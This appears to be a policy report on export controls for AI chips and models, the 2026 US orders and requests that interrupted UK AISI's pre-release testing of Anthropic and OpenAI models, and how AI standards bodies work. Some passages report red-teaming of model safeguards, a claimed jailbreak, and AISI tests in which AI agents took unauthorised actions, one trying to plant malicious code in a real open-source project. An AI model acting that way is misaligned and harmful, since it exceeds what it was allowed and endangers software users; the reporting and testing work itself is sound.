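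Allies have defeated American pressure over export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the chip case is different, because Washington has negotiated for years and because the allies stand to lose sales but not an energy supply they consider vital. ASML would also struggle to build its machines without American parts, whereas a pipeline builder could find other suppliers for much of its equipment.

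### Smaller groups after Russia's vetoes

Russia is still a member of Wassenaar, whose consensus rule lets any member block changes to the control lists. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, Russia has used the rule to keep several items off the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting their own controls. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reports that American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia or carry on without it. Neither had happened by the end of 2025.

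The Wassenaar Arrangement still does routine work. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer have military significance. It mentions no new controls on AI chips or chip-making equipment. The next annual meeting, marking the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, was due in Vienna in December 2026.

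For newer technologies, governments have turned to adopting matching national control lists. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, some chip-making tools and other items that Wassenaar members had not agreed to control. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country has adopted equivalent controls on a particular item, American companies can send that item there without applying for a licence. Japan and Britain were among the first countries to qualify. The Commerce Department decides which countries' rules are close enough and updates a table, without needing a treaty or vote.

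In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU's control list outside the Wassenaar process for the first time, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The additions included quantum computers and chip-making equipment. This gives the 27 member states a common list that Russia cannot block, though each state still decides its own licences.

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, goes further for military goods. Since September 2024, approved companies and government bodies in the three countries have been able to trade most defence items with one another without individual American licences. The most sensitive technology is on an excluded list and remains under the normal rules. To get the exemption, Australia and Britain had to satisfy the State Department that their controls were comparable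 to the American ones. Australia made it a crime to supply certain controlled technology to foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia.

Both schemes reward countries that adopt matching laws. Companies in a qualifying country get American technology faster, which gives them a reason to lobby their government to keep those laws. The AI memoranda offer Britain no such reward for its spending on testing.

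### How well the controls work

Export controls clearly stop some sales. For example, China has never received one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines through legal trade. It is harder to tell how much the controls slow China down, but the evidence suggests that they delay its progress more than they prevent it.

Badly chosen thresholds have weakened some controls. After the United States limited chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for China that fell below the limits. A CSIS report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) cites the Commerce Department's finding that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The department restricted them a year later, but Chinese companies could buy them legally until then and kept the ones they had bought.

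Chinese buyers could also stock up in the months between an announcement and the allies' rules. By ASML's figures, China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch licence requirement took effect. Much of the increase came from old orders that ASML was finally able to fill, so not all of it was stockpiling, but many of the machines still shipped before the controls applied.

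Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little the authorities know about a chip's whereabouts once it has been sold to a middleman in a third country. The December defence bill would require companies to track their chips. It would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, which Chinese companies can use to rent computing power without importing anything.

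Analysts disagree sharply about whether tighter controls would help. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could keep doing so for another employer. Parts would be a bigger problem for China, though Chinese companies could supply some, such as laser light sources, and unauthorised dealers could supply others. Chinese tools for etching and deposition, the steps that carve material from a chip or add it in thin layers, are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips. Chinese lithography tools are still below that level, so losing ASML's machines could set Chinese chipmaking back by years.

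By contrast, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), another Global Times report based on Reuters. ASML has an obvious interest in opposing the Act, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Dassen could still be right, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy a Dutch machine has little reason to try an inferior local one, and a ban would give the local manufacturer a guaranteed customer. But China has subsidised its own toolmakers for years and would probably continue even if ASML could sell freely.

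The least certain effect of chip controls is on AI models. The controls may account for some of the gap of several months that the British institute measured between Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier ones, but differences in talent, money and methods may also contribute. The controls have not kept Chinese developers years behind, if that was the goal. The goal may instead have been to make each advance slower and more expensive. The gap is consistent with success at that, but does not prove it.

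### Why these controls have more force than testing memoranda

Obligation, precision and delegation explain only part of the difference. All three arrangements in the table below have only weak legal force between governments.

| | Wassenaar | US–Japan–Netherlands understanding | UK–US AI memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation between governments | Low | Apparently low; text unpublished | Low, judging by the summary |
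| Precision | High for lists and notices, low for licensing decisions | Unknown, but high in the national rules | Low |
| Delegation | Low | None known | None known |
| National law behind it | Export statutes in each member state | Export statutes in all three countries | None that gives testers access |
| Who faces penalties | Exporters | Exporters, including foreign ones under American rules | Nobody |
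| Main cost of leaving | Less information and no say over the lists | Possible American controls on national companies | Loss of a partner's methods and findings |

The largest difference between export controls and AI testing agreements is that export controls are written into national law. When the Netherlands adopted its rules in 2023, ASML had to obey them regardless of what the three governments had agreed in private. The UK-US memorandum placed no such duty on OpenAI or Anthropic. A British export control would stay in force until a future government repealed it, but testers depend on a company's goodwill for access to each new model.

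It is also easier to forbid something than to require good cooperation. An exporter that is refused permission to ship a machine complies by not shipping it, and a customs officer can check. For a safety test to be useful, a developer has to provide access to the right version of its model, enough time, and staff who can answer questions. A law could require access and fine companies that refused, but it would be difficult to write one that guaranteed a useful test.

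Controls also need a product that buyers can't easily get elsewhere. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines. The machines are enormous, few in number, and dependent on ASML for parts and maintenance long after delivery, so a government with authority over the company has several chances to enforce its rules. AI chips are smaller and far more numerous, so smuggling is a greater problem. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is almost nothing left to control. But the developer of a closed model can cut off a user at once, and in 2026 the American government showed that export powers could reach such models too.

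Britain has less to bargain with than the Netherlands because no single supplier controls testing expertise. If UK AISI stopped sharing its methods, American testers would lose a good partner, but they could hire other specialists and use the methods that the institutes have already published. The United States can't replace the chipmaking equipment that the Dutch company ASML supplies, which helps to explain why American officials have spent years negotiating with the Dutch government and exempted Dutch exports in 2024. Even this leverage may not protect the Dutch from the MATCH Act.

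Governments also have wide discretion over how they use their power to deny exports. ChinaTalk notes that the United States has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered relaxing them and debated whether to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China. The allies could not make Washington keep the controls strict. But American exporters still needed a licence until Washington changed the rule, whereas a White House request was enough to put British access to new AI models in doubt.

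## How export powers cut off shared testing in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop all foreign nationals, including British government testers, from using two of Anthropic's newest AI models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI, and Anthropic appears to have complied without a legal order. The US government reversed both decisions within weeks. Neither decision is known to have broken the UK-US memorandum on AI safety.

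### The June order and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and is meant for the general public. Mythos 5 does more advanced cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered it only to selected users. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

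Soon after the launch in June, another company told the administration it had found a way around the safeguards. An official told Axios for an early report, *Scoop*, that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export law when that failed.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

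The Stack reported that by 15 June more than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the control. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A British citizen working for an American power company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, but the British government's testers could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

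Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes the conditions in the letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic also tightened its safeguards and said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

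### A new reading of export law

The Commerce Department regularly sends is-informed letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds given in the letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department place interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for specific exports if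 there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the second ground had some factual basis, because the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the letter required a licence for every country. The government could reply that Russian or Chinese agents can open an account from anywhere, so a control limited to those countries would be easy to evade. That might justify checks on ordinary customers in Britain, but it is a much weaker reason to shut out a British government institute whose staff American officials already knew.

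It is also unclear whether export law covers AI models. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology. The letter did not identify anything that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The closest precedent is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

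Even if a closed model is covered, its foreign customers may not be receiving an export, because they get the model's answers but not a copy of the model. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud-computing industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

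A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as further evidence that BIS does not already have this power. That isn't conclusive, since Congress sometimes writes laws to confirm powers an agency already has, and an agency can change its opinions. But a company that followed the published opinions had no reason to expect the letter.

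Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with what these models could produce and did not mean to claim authority over AI models in general. If a model writes a working cyberattack for a foreign user, the answer might be technology that the department can control. This is probably the government's best argument, though it would justify restricting certain answers more easily than banning all use.

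A court may never decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government and argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. There is no known ruling. The department withdrew the order within weeks, so a judge could dismiss the case as moot. Legion LegalTech could respond that the case is not moot because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

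In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Members asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. CAISI, which runs joint tests with the British, may therefore also provide the grounds for excluding them.

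The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Kessler said that they did not have to approve an is-informed letter, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. Without an approval requirement, the letters can be issued quickly, but the diplomats who deal with an ally may have no chance to object. However, the Act requires several departments to work together to identify emerging and foundational technologies, so the first of the letter's two grounds may have required more consultation than Kessler described. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all.

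### What Britain lost in June

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order asking officials across the US administration for a British exemption. It had made little progress by 15 June because the Americans were still worried about the security risks of letting the technology go abroad, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was expected to raise the matter with President Trump at the G7 summit that week. Britain does not seem to have received an exemption before Lutnick lifted the order for everyone. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, but it received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

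UK AISI almost certainly had no lawful access to either model from 12 to 30 June, though neither government has said whether it lost access. The order applied to any location outside the United States, and Axios reported that it blocked foreign governments as well as companies. The institute would have needed a licence to use the models lawfully, and nobody has reported that it had one. Anthropic described the partners exempted on 26 June as US organisations.

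The AI Security Institute was soon testing again. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published by the institute, describes cyber tests of Mythos 5 in July, and Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5 includes results from the institute. Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the British were allowed to test Mythos 5 even after Anthropic had restricted it to American organisations. Ticong gives no date for this, so it could refer to an unannounced exemption in late June or, just as plausibly, to the July tests.

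The 18-day interruption did limited damage to the tests because the institute had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. It had a larger effect on British opinion. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that "a decision taken in another country" had cut Britain off from the most advanced AI, and called for more British-owned capability. In early July a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim" and asked ministers how they would reduce the country's dependence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

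### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September but did not give it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute could still use Fable 5.1, which is generally available and uses the same underlying model. But Fable's safeguards block much of the sensitive cyber and biology work that Mythos allows, so tests on it would reveal much less about what the underlying model can do.

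UK AISI also lost the chance to influence the product. Anthropic said in 2025 that government testers received its systems at several stages of development, along with versions it never released and internal security information. Ticong reports that Anthropic had changed its defences in response to the testers' findings.

Anthropic did not explain its decision at first. One possible reason, unrelated to Washington, was what happened during UK AISI's cyber tests in July. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the company's cyber safeguards. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. Investigators found no real-world harm. In August, Anthropic paused some outside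 cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

On 24 September Politico reported another reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". According to Stan, Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The company had written in its launch announcement that it was working with the government to extend access to domestic and international partners.

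The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that OpenAI let UK AISI test the model before its public release in early September. The policy therefore cannot have been as uniform as the official suggested, unless American officials had already finished their own review or the White House had not yet made its request. It is also unclear which other models the request affected. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September, but the published reports do not establish that UK AISI missed all three.

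### The October reversal and the November models

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access and said the two governments had worked closely to preserve it. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, the minister was asked whether the arrangement would last and replied that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent AI summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. The Straits Times reported that the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment when Reuters asked, so the public evidence for the reversal came mostly from the British side.

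Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been in use for almost six weeks by 11 October. It is still unclear whether UK AISI ever received the model.

The institute's work on the next models suggests that access resumed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, which is a developer's report on how it tested a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card and lists a section on UK AISI's testing. Developers normally publish the card with the model, so the institute most likely did at least some of this work before the release.

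It is less clear whether UK AISI had access to OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes attacks on a simulated company network where nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute ran the tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. OpenAI must therefore have given the testers special access, but it may have done so before or after the release.

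Neither case shows whether American officials tested first. Britain may have regained its old position, or it may now test after the Americans but still before release.

### Why a request was enough

The two episodes had similar effects on UK AISI but worked in different ways.

| | June order | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Commerce Secretary | Office of the National Cyber Director |
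| Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Legal force | Binding, with penalties | None |
| Who was to go without | All foreign nationals | UK AISI, until American officials had tested the model |
| End | Letter of 30 June, with conditions | Reported reversal on 11 October |
| Memorandum | Allows for national law | Contains no published promise of access |

The memorandum's exception for national law covers the June order but not the September request. That request broke no published term, but only because the summary includes no promise of access. The full text may contain such a promise, but British officials are not known to have cited one in either episode.

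In June, officials asked Anthropic to hold back its new models. It refused, and the licence order followed. By September, Anthropic was operating under Lutnick's conditions, which required it to cooperate with the government on future models. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that another shutdown could have disrupted those plans. Nobody has shown that the White House threatened the company in September, but Anthropic already had strong reasons to cooperate without a threat.

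Kessler had openly linked export powers to testing in July. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary testing scheme created by the executive order of 2 June. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In June, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not "optimal".

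In some ways a request is harder to oppose than an order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June letter because it was an official act with a stated legal basis. A customer or foreign government that objected to the September request would have had no order to challenge, and the company could say the choice was its own. The request also became public only because someone told Politico.

The Commerce Department could protect allied testers from another order like the one in June by writing an exception for named government institutes. It has already exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from parts of its chip controls. With a similar exception, British testers would keep their access even if a model became subject to licensing. The exception would not help if the government requested that a developer withhold its model, because the developer would still be free to do so.

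### Security and its costs

The American security argument is serious. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and the side that gets it first has an advantage. An official told Axios in June that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Each additional institution with access is another place from which a model or its findings might leak, and UK AISI's incident in July showed that a skilled tester can lose control of an agent, a problem American testers also face.

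Anthropic mainly objected that the evidence did not justify the order. It said that the reported technique had exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer could release anything if such a weakness were enough to recall a model. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, though the experts who signed the open letter also wanted the control lifted. The objection does not fully address the official's argument about strengthening government systems. That argument is based on everything the model can do, so it would apply even if nobody had found a way past the model's safeguards.

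However, the way the order ended does not fit that argument well. Eighteen days is very little time to secure a government's computers, and the published conditions for lifting the controls concern Anthropic's future cooperation. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. The government also restricted OpenAI's new model in the same month, which counts partly against this suspicion, though the difference may be that OpenAI agreed when asked.

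The US government may also want to keep the strongest models for its own operations. Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries. If so, the government has a reason to limit access that has little to do with defending American networks, and that reason would remain even if UK AISI improved its security.

The British objection is mostly about time. Britain runs much of the same software as the United States, and its government also needs to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Britain loses little if American officials test a model first and pass it on while the developer can still change it. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the American review ends, UK AISI can only study a product that others are already using. American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks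 when Politico reported that the British were still waiting.

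## How international standards bodies work

An international standard usually takes about three years to write, but no single government can withdraw it once a standards body has published it. By contrast, one White House request interrupted British access to new models in 2026.

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and Britain's BSI. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which set up SC 42 in 2017.

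### From proposal to publication

A standard usually starts when a national body proposes it. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have agreed to do the work and vote, decide whether to take it on. If they do, a working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies nominate many of these experts, but under ISO's rules the experts act independently, not as national delegates. Countries take formal positions only later, when they comment and vote on the text.

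| Stage | What happens | What approval takes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the project | A majority, with at least five members nominating experts | About 3 months |
| Working draft | Experts write and revise the text | Agreement among the experts | Varies |
| Committee draft | Participating members comment, sometimes over several rounds | Consensus in the committee | Varies |
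| Draft standard | All full ISO members may comment and vote | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | Members vote yes or no | The same two thresholds | 8 weeks |
| Review | Members keep, revise or withdraw the published standard | A vote of the members | At least every five years |

SC 42 had 31 participating members in December 2020, according to ISO. If all of them had voted yes or no on a draft, it would have needed 21 votes in favour. ISO members outside the committee could still have helped to defeat it, because a draft also fails if more than one-quarter of all votes, including theirs, are against it. A sizeable minority can therefore stop a standard, but a single country cannot, unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block a decision alone. ISO also uses "consensus" more loosely than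 Wassenaar does, to mean general agreement without sustained opposition on important points.

An older planning guide from ISO allows three years for a normal project and two for an accelerated one. If every member approves the draft standard, the committee can skip the final vote.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as an example

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, took a little longer than the normal three years. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that the committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study of whether the standard was justified in April 2020, and approved the project plan in October 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the experts were still working on the text, and ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

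The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility for carrying it out, assess risks, check its own performance and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify that it meets these requirements.

The auditor examines the organisation's procedures and does not test what its models can do. UK AISI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacking challenges, whereas an auditor would check whether the developer has a process for assessing such risks, follows it and keeps records. A developer could pass this audit and still release a model that helps people break into computer networks, because the standard sets no limit on a model's abilities. A government therefore can't use the certificate to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.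 The certificate still has some value for safety, since a company with a working management system is more likely to act on a bad test result.

### Who takes part

Americans have a leading role in SC 42. ANSI provides the secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, is an American whose term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. In late 2024 the leaders of the main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Ning Sun of China led the group on computational methods, and another Chinese expert had edited one of the committee's technical reports.

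Many of the experts work for technology companies, which pay for their time and travel. A multinational company can have employees in several national delegations. Other organisations take part as liaisons, which can read the committee's documents and contribute but cannot vote. These liaisons include the European Commission, the WTO, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

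SC 42 accepts any national standards body that wants to join, and it does not test models. Each national body has one vote, so the United States has no more votes than Ireland, although US companies own most of the strongest models. The testing institutes, by contrast, choose their partners and see some models before release.

Open membership also limits what the committee can discuss. SC 42's drafts go to all its members, including China's standards body, so an American or British expert could not use a committee paper to share the sensitive findings that Britain and Canada plan to send through Five Eyes channels.

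### How a voluntary standard gains force

A contract is the simplest way to make a standard binding. A bank can require its software suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a supplier that loses it breaks the contract. Governments can do the same when they buy AI systems, without passing a law.

Laws can also refer to standards. Some laws make a standard compulsory. Others, such as the EU AI Act, treat compliance with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement but let companies meet the requirement in other ways.

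Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about product characteristics. This applies to standards that already exist or are nearly finished. A government may depart from a standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. If a government follows the standard for such an aim, the WTO presumes that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

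Peru used this rule against the EU in a dispute over canned fish. EU law allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard let producers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had not based its regulation on the standard, and the EU changed the regulation. The case shows that a voluntary standard can help overturn a binding law, though the complaining government has to prove that the standard would have worked.

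The rule would be harder to apply to AI. The TBT Agreement covers goods, and a model that runs on its developer's computers and answers questions over the internet looks more like a service. ISO/IEC 42001 may not be relevant to a product regulation either, because it deals with an organisation's procedures. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and enforcement has become less certain since 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the members it needed to hear cases. The rule still gives companies and governments a reason to join SC 42, because a text they helped to write may later limit what foreign regulators can demand.

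### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 17, for example, requires a quality management system. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. It may ignore the standard, but then has to show compliance some other way, which usually costs more.

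A finished standard has this effect only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act, found it satisfactory, and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after publication.

The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Britain's BSI remains a member even though Britain has left the EU. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said the two texts were based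 on fundamentally different concepts of risk. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, which may not affect the organisation's objectives.

BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with the existing standards and found more practical gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and it lets an organisation choose which of its controls to apply. BSI sells standards and related services, so it has an interest in showing that companies need a new standard, but the Commission had already reached the same conclusion.

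JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, and has repeatedly missed deadlines for the others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC says they will be ready in 2026 |
| June 2025 | The Commission moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the end of 2026 |
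| 8 July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC adopts EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The August 2025 deadline was already unrealistic when the Commission set it, since Euronews (2025) had reported two months earlier that the standards would slip to 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who has edited several SC 42 documents, blames the delay on the amount of work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching agreement in an unusually large committee. He adds that the EU wanted standards in areas where no established methods existed. This is probably the most important reason, because a committee can more easily write down a common practice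 than invent one.

The emergency measures saved time by limiting the usual consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made their final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the last formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. Companies would get a standard sooner, but with known objections unresolved.

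Even so, the standards were not ready when the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay in this voluntary process among mostly private bodies as one reason for amending the Act. It postpones the duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products.

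In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC said in July that the new standard "changes everything". The standard took legal effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It was then still the only harmonised standard for the EU AI Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management standard and does not specify how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

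Frontier models have no harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, which can help them show compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity.

### How testers' methods reach standards bodies

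A government institute cannot declare its testing method an international standard. It can publish a draft that others adopt, send its staff to standards committees, or persuade its national body to propose a project. The American institute has the clearest mandate to do this, because Lutnick told it in 2025 to help industry develop voluntary standards.

A testing method can spread before any standards body votes on it. In February 2026, NIST said that the early consensus of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The Network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on that draft. It also refers evaluators to Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, two software packages with many built-in tests. An evaluator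 who uses one of these packages adopts many of its developers' choices about how to run and score a test. If enough evaluators do so, most members of a later standards committee may already work the same way.

National experts can then take this work into SC 42. Wo Chang, a NIST scientist, formerly led its working group on data, and two British experts led its joint group on testing AI systems in 2024. The committee approved a report on benchmarking the quality of AI systems in 2023. Its work on testing, however, covers AI systems in general and not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

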